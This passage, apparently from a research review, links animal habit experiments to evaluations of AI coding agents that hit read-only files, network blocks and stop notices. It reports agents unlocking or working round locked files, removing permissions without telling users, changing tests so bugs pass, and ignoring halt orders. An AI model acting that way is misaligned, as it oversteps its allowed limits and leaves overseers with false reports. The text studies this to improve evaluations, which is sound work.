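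| Version | Learned routine of splitting | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Large file, maximum size | Splits it | Splits it or asks for approval |
| Small file, splitting is free | Splits it | Sends it whole, or splits it to be safe |
| Small file, splitting costs a credit | Splits it | Sends it whole |
| Large bale, new words and tools | Fails if the routine needs the old cues; divides the bale if it is more general | Divides the bale or asks for approval |
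| Small files, minimum size | Splits them further | Joins them or asks for approval |

An agent that asks for approval whenever the gate blocks it is respecting the restriction, so the evaluator can't tell from these versions whether it could have found a way round. To find out, the evaluator can rerun both with instructions that permit splitting and joining, which turns them into permitted reroutes.

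## Making the goal worthless or opening a shortcut

An agent that splits a small file for no benefit seems to be following a routine, but this control requires a task where the routine is pointless from the start. Researchers who study animal learning usually train an action first, then make its result worthless and see whether the subject keeps doing it. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

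### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson reported the first such experiment in 1981. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food at times that did not depend on the lever.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, and others the free food.
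3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed significantly less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill after eating, so illness alone can't explain the difference. None of the rats had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever brings this food with its separately learned dislike of the food. Its pressing therefore met both conditions for goal-directed action.

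The lever must not deliver food during the test. If it did, a rat could press, taste the food and stop because pressing now had an unpleasant result. That would be ordinary trial and error, which can weaken a habit too. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* gives much the same reason for withholding the effects of infants' actions in this kind of test. Rats in both groups press less when no food comes, so the researchers look at the difference between the groups.

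In 2008 Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for children aged 18 to 48 months. Each child used icons on a touch screen to play clips from two cartoons. The researchers then showed clips from one cartoon repeatedly until the child preferred the other. When the icons no longer played anything, children aged two to four chose the icon for the fresh cartoon significantly more often. Children under two show no such effect, or only a brief one, in tests of this kind. Children of all ages in the study had come to prefer the fresh cartoon, so the youngest did not fail simply because they still enjoyed the old one.

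### Longer training and choice

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After the food was devalued, only the 100-press rats cut back. The 500-press rats pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. This result supports the idea that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which a familiar cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

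Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions. As a group, they still pressed less when they had just been given alcohol, but some rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time and others became more sensitive.

Rats also tend to stay sensitive to devaluation if they can choose between actions that bring different foods. A later experiment from Dickinson's laboratory tested this with 42 children aged three and four. Half always had both icons on the screen, and half saw one icon at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. After devaluation, the children who had a choice during training preferred the icon for the fresh cartoon, while the others used both icons about equally.

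One explanation is that a child with a choice of icons keeps learning that a cartoon doesn't play when she doesn't use its icon, while a child who sees one icon at a time has no such comparison. If language models are similar, training that always offers the same single way past an obstacle would be more likely to produce a routine than training that offers several. This is only a guess, but a developer could test it.

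### When the outcome comes anyway

Another way to test an action is to make it unnecessary. In contingency degradation, the outcome keeps its value but comes whether or not the subject acts. The difference an action makes is

Δ*P* = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press, which reduces Δ*P* to zero. The rat still likes pellets, and they still follow its presses as often as before. A rat that presses to get pellets should slow down, while one that presses out of habit should keep pressing as before.

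Free food might also slow the rat by filling it up or keeping it busy eating. To control for this, the experimenter can provide two levers that deliver different foods and make only one of the foods free. If the rat is tracking the effects of its actions, it should mainly reduce its pressing on the lever that delivers the free food.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe an experiment they ran that varied contingency in a small language model. They trained identical copies in pairs, matched for their actions and number of rewards. In each pair, only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, which would happen about once in 65,000 experiments if each copy were equally likely to be faster. So the link between action and reward affected later learning even though the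 number of rewards was the same. But the experiment didn't test whether a model gives up an action that has stopped making a difference.

### Shortcuts that chickens ignore

In the detour task, a researcher can open a shortcut after the animal has learned the long way round. The goal is just as attractive, but the old route now wastes effort. Thorndike tried this with chickens more than a century ago, and according to Kabadayi and colleagues, those that had taken a detour about 75 to 80 times tended to ignore shortcuts he later opened.

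Dogs also tend to stick to a detour they have repeated, especially if they learned it by watching a person, in which case they may be copying what they were shown. Similarly, an agent that found its workaround in a user's instructions may keep using it out of deference.

Some researchers have made the opposite change. They let animals use an opening in the barrier and then closed it. Dogs that had used the opening were worse at the detour afterwards, while dingoes managed it as efficiently as before.

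Ignoring a shortcut can be sensible if the animal doubts that it leads anywhere. Let *d* be the cost of the detour, *s* the cost of the shortcut and *q* the chance that the shortcut is open. If finding it closed also costs *s*, trying the shortcut first costs *s* + (1 − *q*)*d* on average. This is less than *d* when

*q* > *s* / *d*

When the detour is eight metres and the shortcut is two, a chicken should try the shortcut if it thinks the chance of getting through is better than one in four. A chicken that can see a wide gap has little reason to doubt it, but one that has walked the detour 80 times may not have looked. Testing chickens that have never learned the detour would show whether the gap is easy to notice. The *Portia* spiders mostly used the causeway when there was one, but they had not already practised a detour.

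### Five attempts to create habits in people

Researchers have had trouble repeating the effect of long training in humans. The main success was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, in which people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training, they kept pressing.

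de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, two of which repeated the snack experiment closely.

| Task | People | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 and 33 trials per signal |
| Pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 and 96 trials per signal |
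| Keys to win coins, with a fast-paced test | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
| Keys to earn snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses |
| Keys to earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 and 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. People's responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74%, while responses to the signal for the shock they could still receive fell by 2%. Participants in all five experiments responded less for the devalued outcome, and more training did not reliably change this. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most training adjusted at least as well as those with a moderate amount.

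These failures don't show that people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, so three days may be too few to form one. People can also override a habit if they have time to think. In other experiments, overtrained people made more habitual errors than others only when they had to respond very quickly.

### Persistence with other causes

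Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training. But most people in both groups had barely changed their behaviour after devaluation, so the teams concluded that the task produces habits within a day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or said they were full so they could finish sooner. So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, participants received a message that gold would now reduce their earnings.

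Of the 107 students, 36 were in a group that adjusted their behaviour relatively little. This group included 24 of the 55 students with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what we would expect if practice had built habits. People who rated the devalued reward as more pleasant also tended to adjust less. The correlation between the effectiveness of devaluation and the change in behaviour was 0.32, and reanalysing the other teams' data gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so ineffective devaluation probably explains some of the persistence but leaves much of it unexplained.

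The scoring misclassified a few people who never pressed for the devalued reward during the test. It put them in the group that supposedly ignored the reward's value because they had hardly pressed during training either, which left their rate little room to fall.

Persistence is ambiguous even when devaluation has clearly worked. A strong link between the cue and the response may override what a person knows, or the person may have only a weak grasp of what each response brings. This dispute has mainly concerned people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one study, they did as well as other people after brief training, but after 30 more trials per signal, they responded more often than others to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them. This looks like faster habit formation, but De Wit and colleagues suggest that everyone may have formed stronger habits and that the patients were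 less able to override them. On a different task, patients' persistence was related to how well they knew which response earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which cue.

I find the second explanation more convincing for the patients, because it also explains why longer training did not make healthy people persist.

Brain imaging offers preliminary support for the habit explanation in Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence, so the answer may differ between conditions.

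Testing knowledge before devaluing a reward removes part of the ambiguity. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, participants tilted a vending machine left or right to get different rewards. They had to answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt brought which reward before the researchers devalued one of the rewards.

### A proposed experiment on trained agents

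Schulz and Scheuber propose using an AI agent to compare the two explanations, but they report no results from this experiment. Two identical copies of the agent would learn by reward to give particular responses to particular cues, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent it was worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. They would test the agent without feedback. If it kept responding for the worthless outcome, three further comparisons would help explain why.

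| Comparison | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | Persists about equally after both | Persists only after long training |
| Questions about what each response earns | Poor answers | Good answers |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | Still persists | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Silencing means switching off part of the network while leaving the agent's input unchanged. Schulz and Scheuber take the idea from research on learned helplessness, in which animals given shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks that they could escape. For decades, researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether these animals had learned that escape was hopeless, or whether passivity was a default that having control normally suppresses. Researchers then silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they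 turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This favoured the idea that passivity is the default.

The silencing comparison is the most informative of the three because a language model is trained on a lot of text about habits and might imitate the expected behaviour. It is also the hardest to carry out, because researchers must be able to tell the agent's habitual components from its goal-directed ones, and a language model may not have separate components for each.

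In ordinary reinforcement training, a program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the reward usually doesn't appear in the model's input, so it would make little sense to ask the model what a response earns. The experiment needs a visible outcome, such as a copper or silver token that appears after each response and counts towards a score. If the experimenters devalue copper without announcing it, they must present the tokens apart from the responses, because otherwise they would just be training the agent not to respond.

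Developers often save copies of a model at several points in training, so they could apply the same comparisons to circumvention. If later copies persist more with a workaround even though they know it has become useless, fixing the training makes sense. If the agent doesn't know what its commands achieve, clearer tool descriptions may help more.

### Changing the job halfway through

An evaluator without access to the weights can run a simpler version within one session. Suppose an agent has to send alternating survey and photo files through the upload gate that rejects anything over 10 megabytes. All the files are too large, and the agent has started splitting them. Partway through, the user sends one of four messages. From then on, the upload tool returns "received" for everything, so the agent can't learn from the results which response to the message was right.

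| Message | What it changes | Action that depends on the outcome | Continued routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client has withdrawn the survey, and staff must delete any survey files that arrive | The value of delivering the survey | Sends only the photos | Splits and sends both |
| Another office is already sending all the survey files | Whether the agent's uploads make a difference | Sends only the photos | Splits and sends both |
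| The gate no longer has a size limit | The cheapest route | Sends both kinds of file whole | Splits and sends both |
| The client's office has moved to another floor | Nothing relevant | Splits and sends both, as before | Splits and sends both |

The last message shows how often an interruption alone changes what the agent does. None of the messages includes an order to stop, because an agent could obey such an order without considering what its uploads achieve. Delivering the withdrawn survey also has to cause some harm. Otherwise the agent might reasonably finish the delivery in case the client changes its mind, much as people kept earning snacks to eat later.

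The evaluator includes the photo files to check that the change is specific to the survey. For the withdrawn survey, the evaluator can subtract the fall in photo deliveries from the fall in survey deliveries. If survey deliveries fall from 98% to 12% of opportunities and photo deliveries from 97% to 93%, the result is 86 − 4 = 82 percentage points. A result near zero could mean that the agent kept sending both or stopped sending both, so the evaluator should also report the separate rates. If the agent never split a file before the message, the run can't show whether it gives up splitting.

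An agent that passes has adjusted its behaviour to the value or effect of an outcome, but it may still have found the splitting trick by trial and error.

If the agent fails, the routine may come from training or from the session itself. Its context now contains many examples of splitting files, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. The evaluator can send the message after two files in some runs and after 20 in others. In a third set of runs, the harness can replace the earlier commands with a short summary of which files have arrived. If the agent then stops splitting, those commands were probably keeping the routine going. This process differs from the one Adams studied in rats, because the model's weights don't change during the session.

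### Checking that the agent noticed

An agent may also continue because it overlooked or misunderstood the message. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* addresses a similar problem in a phone game about collecting gold. On one day, a message told players that their warehouse was full, so more gold was useless until the next day. On the days before and after, a matching message told them that it was half full. Players had to type in a random three-letter code from each message to continue.

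A code is weaker evidence with a language model, which can repeat three letters without using the rest of the message. Asking which of the remaining files the client still needs is a better check, but the question might itself remind the agent of the change. With an AI agent, unlike a rat or a student, the evaluator can avoid this by copying the run just after the message, then questioning one copy and letting the other continue.

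The evaluator should match the answers to individual runs, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend for individual people. Suppose the agent keeps sending survey files in 35 of 100 runs, and the questioned copy understands the change in 70. If 27 of the 35 persistent runs are among the 30 in which the copy misunderstood, the agent persisted in only eight of the 70 runs where it seems to have understood. Most of the apparent insensitivity to value would then be a failure to understand the message. If persistence were equally common in both groups, the agent would persist in about 25 of those 70 runs, and misunderstanding would explain very little. Because a model's responses are somewhat random, the evaluator should question several copies of each run.

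For the runs in which the agent understood and still persisted, the work on time pressure suggests varying how much reasoning the agent can write before acting, which is the nearest equivalent for a model. If the agent keeps using the workaround only when it can't reason at length, it may have a routine that its reasoning normally overrides. A test that allows long reasoning would then miss behaviour that could appear when a company runs the same model on a faster, cheaper setting.

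## Coding agents that meet a read-only file

Coding agents often work on computers where some files are read-only, so programs can open them but not change them. Companies use this setting to stop agents from changing sensitive code. It also makes circumvention fairly easy to measure. An evaluator locks a file, asks for a change that requires editing it, and records what the agent does after the edit is denied.

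CircumEval, which Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer released in 2026, is an evaluation of this kind. Lim and Neo modelled their read-only scenario on it.

### Eight tasks with no permitted solution

CircumEval planted small bugs in FastAPI, a widely used framework for building web services. For each task, it locked one file so that the agent's account could not edit, replace or unlock it. The request did not mention the lock, so the agent found out about it when its attempt to change the file was denied.

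In five tasks, the locked file contained the bug, and the agent had to make a set of correct tests pass. In the other three, the agent could edit the buggy code, but the locked file was a test that passed only if the bug remained. Either way, the agent could not deliver what the user wanted without getting round the lock. The researchers wanted the agent to stop, name the locked file and describe the change it needed.

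Since no legitimate solution exists, the researchers count a passing test as circumvention. This rule is a little too simple for the tasks with a locked test, which passes if the agent leaves the bug alone. The scoring program therefore also checks for signs of a workaround, and it does not count workarounds that failed.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each agent ran each task 30 times with an ordinary bug report. When the locked file contained the bug, Opus circumvented the lock in every run, GPT-5.4 in 99% and Sonnet in 89%. When the locked file was a test, the rates were 40% for Opus, 66% for Sonnet and 94% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that agents stop more readily when the test is locked because they can complete part of the job by fixing the bug and reporting the conflicting test.

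In most workarounds, the agent applied a correct fix somewhere the lock did not cover. In fewer runs, it changed the tests so that the bug no longer made them fail. This difference matters when judging what the agent was pursuing, because the first approach gives the user working code, while the second gives only a misleading test result.

A second set of four tasks, based on a tool for publishing data, shows how much the rates depend on the task. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The two Claude models circumvented the lock in at least 80% of runs on every task, while GPT-5.4 did so in 19 of 20 runs on one task and never on the other three.

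### Six ways of asking

The researchers also reworded the request and ran each task ten times with each new wording. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for tasks with locked code and the second is for tasks with a locked test.

| Request | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug report | 100% / 40% | 89% / 66% | 99% / 94% |
| Pasted error log and "can you fix this?" | 98% / 20% | 94% / 20% | 10% / 0% |
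| Bug report with "Don't edit read only files" | 100% / 3% | 100% / 10% | 46% / 27% |
| Bug report with a ban on getting access and creating workarounds | 24% / 0% | 22% / 3% | 94% / 33% |
| The same ban with "Report the issue and stop" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Bug report with a request to stop and report if the bug is in a read-only file | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

A stricter prohibition did not always work better. GPT-5.4's circumvention rate with locked code roughly doubled when the researchers replaced the simple warning with the ban on workarounds, partly because of how the ban was worded. It told the agent not to "attempt to get access to it and create workarounds", and some models concluded that a workaround was fine as long as they left the file itself alone. They often read the simple warning just as narrowly, as a ban on unlocking or editing the file.

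Anthropic had seen something similar in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 found loopholes in a customer-service policy meant to prevent modifications by customers. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the company's finding that the behaviour disappeared once the policy's stated aim was to prevent any path to modification.

No agent circumvented the restriction in the 480 runs that used one of the two requests to stop and report. Each agent had only 80 runs with each request, so the true rate for each combination could still be as high as about 4%. The effect may also depend on how specific the instruction is. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes an operations assistant, a model called Muse-Glimmer, whose policy told it to stop and explain if it could not finish a task within its constraints. It still worked around a denied edit to a locked file, then disclosed this in its report. That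 instruction was one item in a general policy, while CircumEval's instructions mentioned read-only files and came with the request itself.

The CircumEval researchers think that agents treat passing the test as the goal and stopping as a failure until the user makes reporting part of the job. This is plausible, but the fall to zero doesn't prove it, since the agents may simply have been obeying an order. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the result with the pasted error log. That request didn't mention permissions or reporting, yet GPT-5.4's rate with locked code was 10%, compared with 99% for the ordinary bug report, and the researchers don't know why.

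### The same lock in real sessions

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. To reduce that suspicion, Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and had a second model, the auditor, play both the user and the computer from that point. As the user, the auditor requested a feature that required editing a particular file. When the agent tried to edit the file, the auditor, as the computer, returned a read-only error.

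A judge model found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions they came from. When shown a continuation and an unrelated real session, the judge picked the continuation as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. In the same test, it picked the original sessions in 43%.

The three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, tried to get round the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions, with GPT-5.6 Terra the highest. These figures are similar to CircumEval's but measure something different, because Lim and Neo's judge also counts failed attempts, even a simple permission change. An agent that tried once to unlock the file and then reported the problem would count as circumventing the lock here but not in CircumEval.

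One person reviewed ten of the locked-file cases without first seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on eight but could not decide the other two. This makes a gross error unlikely, but it can't show that the rates are accurate to within a few percentage points.

Because the auditor made up the computer's replies, the lock was also harder to remove in some sessions than in others. Some agents removed it within a step or two, while others kept being refused, including one Kimi K3 run that tried six workarounds. The overall rate therefore combines agents that changed one setting with agents that searched for a way around the lock.

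### A fault to repair or a rule to respect

A read-only error is ambiguous. Someone may have locked the file on purpose, or the setting may have been left behind by accident when a colleague copied the file from a backup. A developer who thinks it was an accident will usually make the file writable and carry on.

GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour in one session fits this reading at first. It wrote that it would "restore owner write permission", as though something had broken. When that failed, it found a second, stronger lock, removed that too, and never mentioned either to the user. Lim and Neo take this to mean that Terra had recognised a deliberate protection. But in the words they quote, Terra explains only why its first attempt had failed, and it may still have thought it was making a repair.

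To deal with the ambiguity, Lim and Neo repeated the same 100 sessions with an explicit rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped their attempts entirely, while the judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 sessions (95% confidence interval about 8% to 21%). Kimi's rate without the rule had been at least 87%, so the rule prevented most of its attempts too.

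In one of the two flagged sessions described in the paper, Kimi wrote, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it", and then tried several routes. It had understood the rule and set out to defeat it. In the other, Kimi tried to change the file's permissions straight after the denial, then reread the rule, left the file alone and put its change in a file it was free to edit. The attempt to change permissions looks more like a habitual response, made before Kimi had taken the rule into account. Using the other file may even have been allowed, since the rule protected the original file and did not forbid the feature.

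This also makes the zeros for Terra and DeepSeek harder to compare with CircumEval's results. The judge's instructions allow edits to unprotected files that the task legitimately needs, so the judge might not have flagged an agent that read the rule narrowly and built the feature in one of those files. CircumEval was designed to catch that kind of narrow reading.

The zeros also don't show that the two models had mistaken the lock for a fault, because the rule both stated that the lock was deliberate and forbade touching it. An agent that already knew the lock was deliberate, but ignored it until ordered not to touch it, would have changed its behaviour in the same way.

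Separating these possibilities requires two more versions of the project's instructions, neither of which forbids anything. According to one, the release team locked the file on purpose; according to the other, a failed backup left it read-only by mistake. If an agent unlocks the file often in the second version and rarely in the first, it is responding to the reason for the lock. If it unlocks the file equally often in both and stops only when the rule forbids it, it is responding to the prohibition.

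Another approach is to leave the file unlocked. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), researchers gave an agent a summary of earlier work and a task that required editing a certain file. When the summary included a user's instruction not to touch that file, the agent's plan avoided it in 98% of 48 runs. Without the instruction, the plan avoided the file in 6% of runs. The agent was never denied access, so it can't have been reacting to an apparent fault. However, the researchers recorded only the agent's plans, and the results on locked files show that an agent can acknowledge a rule and then break it.

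### A notice that blocks nothing

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested actions as well as plans. Each agent had a valid login for a server and had to check how much disk space was free. When it connected, it received a notice that the server was closed to AI agents and that they should disconnect and inform their operators. The notice did not block anything. In the control runs, the harness hid the notice.

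GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each stopped in all five runs with the notice and finished the task in all five without it. Results varied more in a larger experiment with 20 runs per model. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped every time, GPT-4o stopped in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, mostly failed to connect properly. With the notice hidden, the five models completed 98 of 100 runs.

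Hiding the notice shows that it caused agents to withdraw, but not whether any unusual message would have had the same effect. To test this, Munirathinam changed the notice's command word from "deny" to "throttle" or "warn" and kept the rest of the text the same. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs in which it saw one of these milder notices, so the agents were responding to what the notice meant.

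Authorisation also affected whether GPT-4o stopped. When the standing instructions stated that the server's owner had approved the check, it stopped in only one of five runs, while GPT-4o mini still stopped in all five.

The timing of the order also mattered. In a longer task, the agents received an order to halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini continued in all 40 runs. In half of these, the order appeared in the output of a command, and neither model mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least obedient of the four at login, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in command output.

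A denial from a locked file also arrives mid-task, in a command's output, so the login results may overestimate how well an agent would respond to a notice attached to a denial. The models are also fairly old. Since an agent could ignore the notice by continuing, the study is evidence about whether agents respect a rule, but not about how they get around a block.

### Agents released since

More recent agents have usually avoided forbidden routes that were labeled as such. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, October 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one set of tasks, the service the agent was supposed to use refused its request. The documentation described an older route that would have worked but marked it "do not use". The agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs.

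This doesn't show that agents respect restrictions more than they did in CircumEval. The label was an explicit rule, and an explicit rule was enough to stop Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the locked-file sessions. To find out whether newer models behave better, we would need to give them the old tasks, with a lock and no rule.

Dhuri had also planned to measure the effect of a page of written rules. In three sets of tasks, a filter blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Because of a scripting error, the runs with and without the rules were done only with this filter on. Agents made forbidden requests in three of 45 runs without the rules and two of 45 with them, far too few to show whether the rules had an effect.

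All five of those runs came from OpenCode. In one, the agent sent seven requests to a destructive function, varying the type of request and the credentials. Each denial came with a message that a gate had blocked the request, so the agent had little reason to suspect a fault. Its attempts look like retrying or search, though seven requests in a single run are too few to tell which.

OpenAI's own tests also suggest some improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, not just circumvention. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also found Astra more likely to respect security restrictions.

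### What the sequence of attempts can settle

In nearly every CircumEval run with locked code, the agent first tried to unlock the file, replace it or gain administrator rights. When these direct attempts failed, it switched to a workaround that left the locked file untouched.

This rules out the simplest form of blind retrying, where the agent repeats the same action. Random variation is also unlikely, because the order hardly changed from run to run. But an agent that tried familiar moves in a fixed order would produce the same record. A planner might too, because direct routes are quick and often work.

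The choice of workaround is some evidence of learned routines. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 favoured different methods in the same harness, so the difference probably came from the models. The researchers suspect that training has strongly rewarded agents for getting tests to pass and rarely for reporting that they can't. However, favouring one method doesn't rule out planning, since programmers who plan their work also have favourite tools.

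Some of the behavior also suggests planning. In one run, the agent made a second change only to make its first take effect. It seems to have predicted how the software would respond, unless it had often seen the two steps together in training. Some models also read the warning narrowly, writing that a workaround was acceptable because it did not count as editing the file. This suggests that they chose the workaround by comparing it with the rule, but such written reasoning needs to be checked separately.

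Feedback-guided search remains a possible explanation throughout, because the agents could run the tests after each attempt and keep whatever made them pass. Neither CircumEval nor the audit of real sessions removed that feedback, and several other controls are also missing.

| Open question | Missing control |
|---|---|
| Does the agent find its workaround by watching the test results? | Withheld feedback, as with the string below the board |
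| Does it attack the lock for the sake of the task? | Goal-absent control, with a locked file that the task does not need |
| Does the sight of a lock trigger the sequence even when the lock makes no difference? | Inert restriction, as with the inverted trap |
| Does the sequence depend on familiar commands and errors? | Transfer to an invented file system |
| Does the agent stop if the user no longer needs the fix? | Outcome devaluation |
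| Does it change its route when it knows about the block beforehand? | Announced block, as in the detour task |

The CircumEval transcripts are public, so anyone could begin to answer the last question without running another agent. When warned "Don't edit read only files", the two Claude models still circumvented the lock in every run with locked code. If they took the warning as a ban on direct routes, they should have skipped those routes for a workaround more often than they did after the ordinary bug report. If they were following a fixed sequence triggered by any denial, they would still have tried to unlock the file first. The warning doesn't identify the locked file, so most agents would probably still try one ordinary edit, and the comparison should start with what they did next.

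## Retries and reroutes under enforced security policy

In CircumEval, an agent could succeed only by getting around a locked file. Company restrictions usually leave a permitted way to do the job, even if it is slower. An agent that can't install software for the whole machine can often install it in its own folder, and one that can't download a file from a blocked website can look for it on a site the company allows. This makes persistence harder to judge, because an agent that keeps working after a denial may be doing what its user wants.

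Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this kind of persistence with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. They tested 12 agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

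- **Control:** the agent has administrator rights, can write anywhere and can reach the whole internet.
- **Non-root:** the agent has an ordinary user's account, without administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** the agent has an ordinary account with further limits, can write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and can reach only 205 listed internet domains.

Nobody told the agents about the policy. When it blocked them, they saw only ordinary errors, such as a "forbidden" code from the network or a message that a folder was read-only. The operating system enforced the policy, so an agent could not escape it by starting another program.

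### Checking that a solution exists

Before interpreting any results, Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task could still be solved under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote a new solution that complied with the policy. The remaining seven were impossible because six require writing to a read-only folder and one needs a data file available only from a blocked website.

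Suppose an agent tries 30 sources for a package and fails. If an allowed source had the package, the agent missed a route that a better planner might have found. If none did, planning could not have helped, and the run shows only how long the agent took to stop. The agent doesn't know at the start whether an allowed source has the package, so its first few attempts are reasonable either way.

Mixing the seven impossible tasks with the others would distort the results considerably. Under the strictest policy, the impossible tasks make up about 9% of the trials with complete records but nearly a third of the denials.

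The check has limits because agents may be unable to solve a task that the researchers could. In one task, the agent has to set up a web server that accepts code over a secure login. The researchers' solution involved writing a replacement login service that worked without a system account. Another task counts as solvable, although no agent solved it even under the control policy.

The original scoring program also recorded some successful, permitted reroutes as failures. In one task, agents built a working database program in their workspace, but the scoring program looked for it only in the usual system location. All 36 trials under the strictest policy failed. When the researchers changed the scoring program to check the workspace too, 81% passed.

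The opposite error occurred on the task with the blocked data file, where agents had to count the tokens in a dataset they could not download. In 13 trials, the agent still passed by submitting the exact count. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised it. If so, neither retrying nor finding another route explains these passes.

### Few agents stopped early

The table shows how runs ended on the 82 solvable tasks. A small remainder ended in technical errors.

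| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents don't give up more often under a stricter policy. This is probably true of quick surrenders, but a failed run counts as an early stop only if it is among the shortest tenth of runs on its task. An agent that worked for half an hour, decided the job could not be done and said so would count as having produced a wrong solution.

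Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5's success rate across all 89 tasks fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Grok seems to have put much more work into completing the tasks, though cost alone doesn't show whether that work was planned.

### What the denial counts include

Under the strictest policy, a third of the trials with complete records had at least one denial. Network denials were by far the most common.

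| Kind of denial | Trials with at least one | Total denials | Average in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination that had already refused the agent in the same trial. One trial had 86 such attempts on a single destination. The researchers warn in the paper's appendix that a deliberate retry is indistinguishable from an automatic one, so these repeats may not show that the agent was retrying blindly. Package installers often retry failed requests automatically. If an installer makes one request and four automatic retries, an agent that runs it twice produces ten denials from two decisions.

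The comparison between kinds of denial is also less reliable than it looks, because the two kinds were recorded differently. A proxy, which all internet traffic had to pass through, logged the network denials. The researchers identified file-system denials from error messages in the agent's transcript, and they merged repeated messages that came from one denied operation. All 158 trials with a file-system denial contained exactly one, which is suspiciously regular for 12 different agents, so the merging may have hidden some real repeats. That would also weaken the finding that agents never retried after errors that looked final, such as a read-only message.

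To find out what the model chose, an evaluator needs to record the agent's tool calls separately from the network requests those calls cause. Switching off automatic retries in the installers would also help.

Even an accurate count would miss some planners. Davidovich and colleagues point out that an agent leaves no denials if it anticipates the policy and never tries a blocked action. An agent whose usual way of doing the task happens to be allowed also leaves none.

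### Building another route

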